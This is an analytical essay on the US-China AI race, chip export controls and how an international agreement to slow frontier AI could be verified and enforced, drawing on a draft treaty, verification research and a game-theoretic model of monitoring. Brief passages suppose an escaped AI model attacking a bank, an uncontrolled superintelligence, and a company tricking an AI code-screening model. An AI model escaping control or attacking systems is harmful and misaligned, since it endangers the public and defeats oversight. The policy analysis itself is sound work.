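Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out roughly how much heat the buildings can remove, and therefore how much power the computers can use. They used records of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

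Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had computing capacity equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site, has about 14 times as much as the central estimate and about eight times as much as the top of the range. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

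Epoch AI lists a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents as the world's largest in August 2024. Horinger's capacity in November 2026 therefore matched the world record from 27 months earlier.

Chinese models aren't nearly that far behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap may be up to nine months. Parekh puts the earlier gap at three to six months, and says Chinese companies had stayed so close by smuggling in Nvidia chips, renting others in nearby countries, and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation).

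According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), renting chips in foreign data centres would by itself give China remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. Comparing the largest sites therefore makes China look weaker than it is, though the comparison is still useful for judging what China could do with chips on its own soil.

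China's main advantage is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think that building power plants quickly could help China narrow the gap with the US. But a country also needs chips to use that power for AI.

### Export controls

The United States tries to keep those chips scarce. In November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy was the H200, and only with a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was building up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

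The two governments' rules also leave Chinese buyers little opportunity to use Nvidia's H200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that regulators required Chinese customers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

Large chip sales would still matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

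In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies from getting round the controls by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to provide significant computing power from controlled chips to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. ServerNews published its forecast of 2.8 million chips before this rule, so the real figure may be much lower.

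Huawei is unlikely to fill the gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect it to still be behind Nvidia in 2030 because the controls restrict what it most needs to grow. This includes high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to prevent it from sitting idle. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

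Export controls make it less dangerous for the United States to slow down, because they hold China back too. Amodei relies on this in his plan to negotiate with China on safety while keeping the controls.

Chinese leaders have reason to object to an agreement to slow down together while the United States still blocks China's access to chips, because it would preserve the American lead. Soviet leaders rejected the Baruch Plan for a similar reason. Export controls may also increase enmity, which makes every team less careful in the race model. The United States could offer to loosen the controls in return for limits it could check, but it would lose that bargaining power if it loosened them first.

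### Slowing down alone

When one country restricts AI development, some of the work may move elsewhere, since researchers can emigrate and code can cross a border in seconds. Chinese companies, for example, used foreign data centres to rent chips they couldn't freely import.

A restriction is weaker when developers can move their work abroad, but it may still reduce the danger. Suppose a country bans 100 dangerous training runs and 30 of them move abroad. The ban has still prevented the other 70, and it increases the total danger only if the relocated runs are more than about three times as risky as they would have been at home. That could happen if the new host had no safety rules.

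Frontier training is also harder to move to another country than most other computing. A country that controls the supply of chips can attach conditions to them, as the United States already does for other purposes.

A leading country that slows down also uses up its lead. If the rival keeps going at full speed, the time until it catches up is:

time = lead ÷ (1 − the leader's new speed)

If a country with a nine-month lead stops completely, its rival catches up after nine months. The rival takes 18 months if the leader continues at half its old speed, and three years if it continues at three-quarters. However the leader spreads out the delay, it can set back its own progress by a total of nine months before the rival catches up.

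That is less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain, and the waits he proposes between models could also use up the whole lead. A long slowdown would therefore require a wider lead or a similar slowdown in China.

Nine months is also a large gap in capability. At METR's latest growth rate for time horizons, a country nine months behind has models that can handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the leading country's models can. A president might be very reluctant to give up that lead, even for safety.

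Other countries may copy the restriction instead of taking advantage of it. Companies often follow European rules worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". Governments copy one another as well. New York's AI law resembles California's, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed Nixon's decision to give up American biological weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly continued its weapons programme, so a country that appears to follow an example may not change its behaviour.

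Countries can also copy each other's lack of restraint. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that lawmakers in the United States and China seemed to be retreating from ambitious proposals for fear of falling behind the other country. Lobbyists in Washington argued that strict rules would hand America's advantage to China. The Chinese government backed away from stricter proposals amid a debate in which some called failing to develop "the greatest threat to security".

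### Europe's position

The European Union regulates frontier models more heavily than the United States does, but its developers build very few of them. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European ones. Europe therefore has less to lose by restraining its own developers, though doing so also reduces the risk from AI less.

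The European Union's power comes mainly from its market. American companies want to sell to its roughly 450 million people, so they have a strong reason to test and document their models as European law requires. But a company can instead keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a model there that could handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Meta could still develop the model.

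Many European leaders worry that the rules are holding back their own companies. In July 2025, executives from dozens of firms, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to important parts of the AI Act. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying by up to 16 months the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The proposal kept the main duties for frontier models in place, so it eased the rules on some uses of AI more than those aimed at the gravest dangers.

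Looser rules would probably not be enough for Europe to catch up. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, reported in 2024 that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. He also blamed a shortage of private investment and a market still divided by national rules. The Commission is planning public support for very large computing centres, which addresses an obstacle other than regulation.

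Europe has more influence over chips than over models. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government doesn't let it sell those machines to China. Any agreement that relied on controlling chips would need Europe's help, even if Europe never built a leading model.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When the leaders of the main American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, neither government welcomed it. TechRadar reports that Trump said the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted "to keep it that way", and that "whoever wins AI, wins". In terms of the two-country game, he was describing a prize that goes entirely to one side.

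Amodei's essay had warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Chinese officials called such appeals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt AI governance. They were rejecting how American companies had described China, which doesn't necessarily mean that Beijing dismisses the risks. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said on his visit to Washington later that month that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

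Suspicion had already been growing. In July, Chinese state media and commentators said the United States wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage, according to Asia Times (2026).

The US and China made two agreements on AI during Xi's three-day state visit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and would create a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both in a statement that gave few details. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

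If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick explanation through the incident channel could stop China from retaliating, if the officials believed it.

These agreements don't limit how fast either country develops AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time of the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent later expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. That might help each side recognise a dangerous model, but it wouldn't require either to stop building one.

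The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on rented chips took effect. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that it shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. This limit on use is easier to accept than a limit on development, because neither country has to give up any progress. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

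Small agreements sometimes lead to larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and in August signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before. The attack on Hugging Face was much less frightening, and Trump's remarks suggest that it hadn't persuaded him to slow down.

### "If we slow down, China wins"

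This claim depends on five assumptions, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

China might keep developing AI even if other countries restricted it, since none of the agreements reported from the 2026 summits commits it to slow down. But the United States hasn't committed to slow down either, and Trump has said he wants to stay ahead, so Chinese officials can make the same argument about America. If both governments fear domination but also take the risk of catastrophe seriously, each might slow down once it trusted the other to do the same, though nobody has tested this with a serious offer.

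Whether China would catch up during a U.S. slowdown depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If the United States leads by nine months, a two-month delay would leave most of that lead intact, while a two-year halt would use it up, unless export controls slowed China as well. The size of the lead is also uncertain. If it were three months, the United States could lose first place after even a fairly short slowdown.

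The evidence is weakest for the claim that China's progress in AI doesn't depend on America's. Chinese companies have trained on the outputs of American models, so slower American progress would give them less to learn from. Better security would also limit what they could learn, and stricter control of chips would help slow them too. But China has skilled researchers of its own, so it wouldn't stop just because the United States did.

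**The first country to build superintelligence would win only if it could control it.** If a race between two countries produces an AI system that nobody controls, both lose. Even with control, being first may not be decisive, since Chinese companies have often matched American models within months. But recursive self-improvement could quickly turn a few months' lead into an advantage that no rival could overcome.

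**A Chinese victory would be worse than the extra risk from racing.** Suppose a slowdown cuts the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points but raises the chance of a Chinese victory by 20. The slowdown is worthwhile for an American who thinks a Chinese victory would be less than a quarter as bad as a catastrophe. Someone who expects permanent dictatorship might think it would be worse than that, while someone who expects a rich but less free world might think it would be much less bad. People in other countries may care much less whether the US or China wins.

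The claim is a strong objection to a long halt by the United States alone. It is much weaker against a slowdown shorter than the American lead, especially if export controls stay in place. An American law that slowed the leading companies together for a few months could make them safer without putting China ahead.

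## Checking and enforcing an agreement to slow down

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should make the major decisions about military AI, but neither government explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). An agreement to slow AI development would need more detail, because a country that holds back its companies could lose its lead to a rival that secretly carries on. That country will want verification, a way to check that the rival is keeping the agreement, and will want to know what it can do if the rival isn't.

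### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the full text of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues think other countries would have to join, because the next-closest developer could otherwise catch up within a couple of years.

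The limits depend on how many operations a company uses for training:

- Up to 10²² operations, a company needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it must submit its code and data for review, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- A company may not add more than 10²³ operations of further training to a model that already exists.

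The ban would begin at a hundredth of the computing power that California uses as its threshold for a frontier model, and at about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

To enforce these limits, inspectors first have to find the chips. Each country would have 120 days to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to put them in sites that inspectors can visit. Countries would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Tracking new chips looks feasible because very few companies make the most advanced chips or the memory they need.

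A more detailed timetable starts with the largest groups:

| H100s in the group | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registering the group |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest sites, each deadline falls at about the time a group of that size could finish an illegal training run. The timetable allows the smallest groups two years, but the treaty's own text allows all groups only 120 days.

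Large data centres are hard to hide. Each H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can pick up the power lines and waste heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of electricity, in case someone has turned one into a data centre. To find smaller groups of chips, the authorities would rely more on sales records, interviews and tip-offs.

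Inspectors then need to know what the chips are doing. Chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore have slow cables fitted between the chips, so that a company could run models but not train large ones.

Scher and colleagues sketch one hypothetical way for governments to build up to a full treaty in stages, without recommending it. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, banks or hospitals. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. The full treaty would take effect only after they had negotiated limits and tried out inspections. The incident channel and dialogue that the two countries agreed to in September 2026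 resemble parts of the early stages. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange was due by November.

### Which checks are ready

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to check that known chips are doing what their owners claim, and that nobody has a large stock of hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks:

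| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a record of its activity for confidential analysis | Needs years of work, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the owner declared | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but still have to build and test them |
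| Sensors | Power meters and other instruments show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Governments protect and reward staff who report violations | Ready now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready now |
| National intelligence | Spies, satellites and intercepted messages reveal hidden work | Already in use |

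The technical layers matter most for checking exactly what a chip has done, but Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand a capable government trying to cheat secretly. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

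Inspectors could start work sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that governments could send them into data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras. An early agreement would therefore depend on having foreign officials on site, which governments may find harder to accept than a sealed device.

Several imperfect checks can work well together. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one will expose it is about 88%. The three checks that are ready now aren't fully independent, though, because whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if everyone involved in a secret project is loyal or frightened enough to keep quiet.

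### Why research is harder to check than chips

The draft treaty would also ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, because better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit on operations, as they would California's threshold. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, the coalition would have to lower its ban from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ operations after five years to keep the same limit on capability. That is below the level at which the draft requires any permission. After three years of such progress, the 16 H100s that need two years to reach the illegal threshold could produce an equally capable model in about 27 days.

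A single discovery could undermine the treaty more than the steady trend could, and with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of seven.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how to enforce a research ban. The main problem is that early experiments are small. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty lets people own 16 H100s without monitoring.

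Inspectors have a better chance of catching secret research when the researchers try to use what they have discovered. Many ideas work in small experiments and fail in larger ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth pursuing. If inspectors review the code for every large training run and look for unfamiliar methods, a secret team can't easily scale up its results in a declared data centre, though it could still use a hidden one.

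There are also fairly few people who can do this research, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut it to 1 to 10% of its former level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. He calls this figure speculative. It matters because a few talented people might make the discovery that undermines the treaty.

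Automated AI research makes an agreement harder to check and enforce. A government can watch 10,000 scientists, but a secret project could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher on hidden chips. Inspectors would then have to check how existing models were being used, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to be a serious problem, but warned that checking their use would become harder as models improved, and might become impossible. By October 2026, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research substantially at Anthropic, so a treaty signed now would be considerably harder to enforce than the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

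An AI model could also help inspectors by screening a company's code for banned research and reporting only suspicious results, without showing the code to foreign officials. But inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted all its code and didn't trick the model.

### Secret data centres

Scher regards hidden data centres as the hardest problem for a research ban, because a government could use them both for experiments and to run AIs that do research. Supporters of an agreement reply that hidden data centres would be too small to matter. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. On this view, a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with projects run openly.

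The remaining 1% could still be a lot. For example, 1% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 would equal about 11,000 H100s, which could reach the draft treaty's illegal threshold in about a day and 10²⁶ operations in three and a half months. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Many of those chips may be in known data centres, but inspectors would have to account for them.

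The comparison with open projects also works only if those projects are still advancing. During a complete halt, even a slow secret project would eventually get ahead. Small hidden sites are therefore more dangerous under a long halt than under an agreement that lets open development continue slowly.

### Military and commercial secrets

An inspector who can tell whether a data centre is training a banned model may also learn how a company trains its permitted ones, or what an army uses its computers for. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats this conflict between transparency and security as one of the main challenges for verification. Another is that a country can't easily prove it doesn't have something, such as a secret data centre.

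Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors from taking data out of a site and allow more automated checks at sensitive facilities. Baker and colleagues favour devices that both sides have examined and that reveal only whether the real work matches what was declared. These devices might eventually protect most secrets, but nobody has yet shown that they can withstand a determined government.

Until then, if military sites faced lighter checks, a government could cheat by moving its project onto an army base. The two countries would have to choose between exposing some secrets and tolerating this gap in the treaty. They might reasonably prefer a narrower agreement that left fewer military computers in doubt.

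### Why the time to respond shrinks

Even good monitoring is useless if it finds a violation too late. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how much time countries would have. In Gan's model, one country is six months behind the other. That is close to Chinese models' average lag of seven months since 2023, an Epoch AI figure cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

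The country behind makes progress in two ways, by doing its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn, so catching up takes longer than six months. In a simple version of the model:

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research. If about four-fifths of its progress comes from learning, u is 3.9 and the answer is about 2, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months. Gan's full model also starts from 12 months.

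Both countries might agree to stop but keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Four times as much compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year. The leader stays just as far ahead in capability, but the later a follower starts cheating, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up.

Gan then asks whether the countries could afford enough monitoring to make cheating a bad bet. In the example, each gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time. If the other does, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets only 1. With a chance p of detection in time, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when:

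2.5 ≥ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2

So p has to be at least 32%. If monitoring would expose a violation at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of exposing it within w months is:

p = 1 − e^(−mw)

To reach 32%, m × w must be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than 1.5, which is what it gains from cooperating instead of racing. The highest rate they will pay for is therefore 0.056 a month. At that rate they need at least 6.89 months to catch a cheat, and the time available falls below this at month 18.9:

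| Month in which the follower starts to cheat | Months it needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed | Will both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to either country.

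The limit of 18.9 months depends heavily on the payoffs and monitoring cost, which Gan chose for illustration, so it is not a forecast. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until at least month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls to month 10.9. The general finding depends less on these values, because a cheat with more chips will usually need less time.

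Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader amounts to winning, which may exaggerate the temptation to cheat. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does not respond. The follower gets ahead, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first.

In another way, the example allows too much undetected cheating. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of getting away with it. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country in the example would pay for.

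### What this means for Plan A

Plan A is the best-known proposal for a long pause. The AI Futures Project set it out in July 2026 in a scenario called *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They stop frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence but believes they can slow it down until the world is ready. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the group rejects a permanent pause because it would almost certainly collapse and would give secret projects longer to succeed.

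In Gan's example, cooperation lasts less than a third as long as Plan A's five-year pause. If compute kept doubling every six months, each country would have about 1,000 times as much by the end of the five years. Extending Gan's equations to month 60 gives the follower a catch-up time of little more than a month. Gan's pause begins at an earlier stage of AI development, so these figures don't apply directly to Plan A. But Plan A still needs some way to keep the time for a response from running out.

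Gan suggests that both countries could commit to the same safety research and verify it, which would make cooperation safer and therefore worth more to each of them. In the example, this extends the agreement to month 25.5. Gan also suggests that monitoring could become stricter over time. Finding a violation after ten months is soon enough at the start, but a year later the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so violations would have to be found sooner.

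The most direct remedy is to limit the growth of compute. If the stock of chips stayed the same, the time needed to catch up wouldn't shrink. The draft treaty lets its governing council cap annual chip production for this reason. Under Plan A, the countries would instead destroy the compute built after the deal if the deal broke down. That would undo much of the growth that makes cheating quicker, but it wouldn't affect hidden chips. A cap would burden the public more than Plan A's approach, because people also need chips to run existing models.

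Plan A's monitoring might be cheap. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Governments would probably pay that if they took the danger seriously. But Gan counts only resources in the cost of monitoring. If a government also counts the secrets it might lose, the total cost could be more than twice as high, which would rule out an agreement in Gan's example.

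*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to press it to accept a mutual one. A deal that let China catch up might be easier to sign but would be harder to keep. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. At the example's monitoring cost, two such countries can't start an agreement.

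### Responding to a breach

Under the draft treaty, a country that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The other country must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask for an inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council approves, the suspected country must let inspectors in within 24 hours.

The council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites or block a finding that it had broken the treaty. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side wouldn't learn from it what was happening at the site. The formal procedure would therefore work much better against third countries than between the two that matter most.

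If talks fail, members can restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or go to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A country may take these steps if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The council reviews the steps, and members promise not to retaliate. A country that wants to leave the treaty must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips, and it can still face attack if it then tries to build superintelligence.

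Scher and colleagues think the threat of force is necessary because a government that doesn't believe in the danger might ignore everything else. They point to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons. A government under attack might not keep its promise to stay calm, especially if it thought the evidence was false. The threat may also deter less than they hope, since a rival might doubt that anyone would risk nuclear war over a data centre.

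Plan A tries to avoid this by making chips easy to destroy without killing anyone. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. They could also build the new sites in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either side could then cripple the other's AI programme if it accepted losing its own. This seems much safer than bombing, though a false alarm or a stolen code could still cause enormous damage. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes this stalemate in detail but has almost nothing on how the two governments would make decisions together. Governments can use kill switches to punish a clear breach, but not to resolve a disagreement about whether a new model is safe.

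Gan's countries respond more mildly, by restarting their own development. That carries no immediate risk of war, but it brings back the race the agreement was meant to prevent. The threat to restart is believable only if a country would rather race than let its rival get ahead. In a version where racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather wait, so the threat doesn't work until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

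### Whether pacing is easier to check than a halt

A halt is easier to check at first than pacing, which lets companies keep training within an agreed limit. If all large training runs are illegal, inspectors only have to establish that nobody is carrying one out. Under pacing, they have to judge whether each new model stays within the limit. They need to measure its capabilities and may have to examine its code and data, which exposes more secrets. A company could also hide a forbidden advance inside a permitted run.

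Over several years, pacing has some advantages compared with a halt. A lasting halt has to stop research on algorithms as well as large training runs, and small experiments are the hardest to detect. Pacing can leave more of that research legal. Open projects would also keep moving ahead of secret ones, and a country that broke one limit might gain only a small lead, which its rival could close. But these advantages disappear if the pace is so slow that it is almost a halt.

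Gan models what happens when one country paces while the other races, but not what happens when both pace together. One rule Gan tests makes the leader's researchers use a model from several months earlier, which resembles the wait that Amodei proposes. It cuts the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most when its models are already very capable, so the follower can catch up at the most dangerous time. Spreading the delay more evenly and using more compute for safety lowers the worldwide risk to 41%. Gan's risk figures are assumptions too, and a wait of two or three months might do less harm. Still, a country that paces alone should avoid saving most of the delay for the end.

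If both countries are willing, they could begin with a short halt to large training runs and use the time to test better ways of checking compliance. Plan A starts similarly: each country declares its compute, and the whole world stops new training runs while governments negotiate. The halt would need a limit on new chips or an early review date, because the time available to respond to cheating would shrink from the first day.
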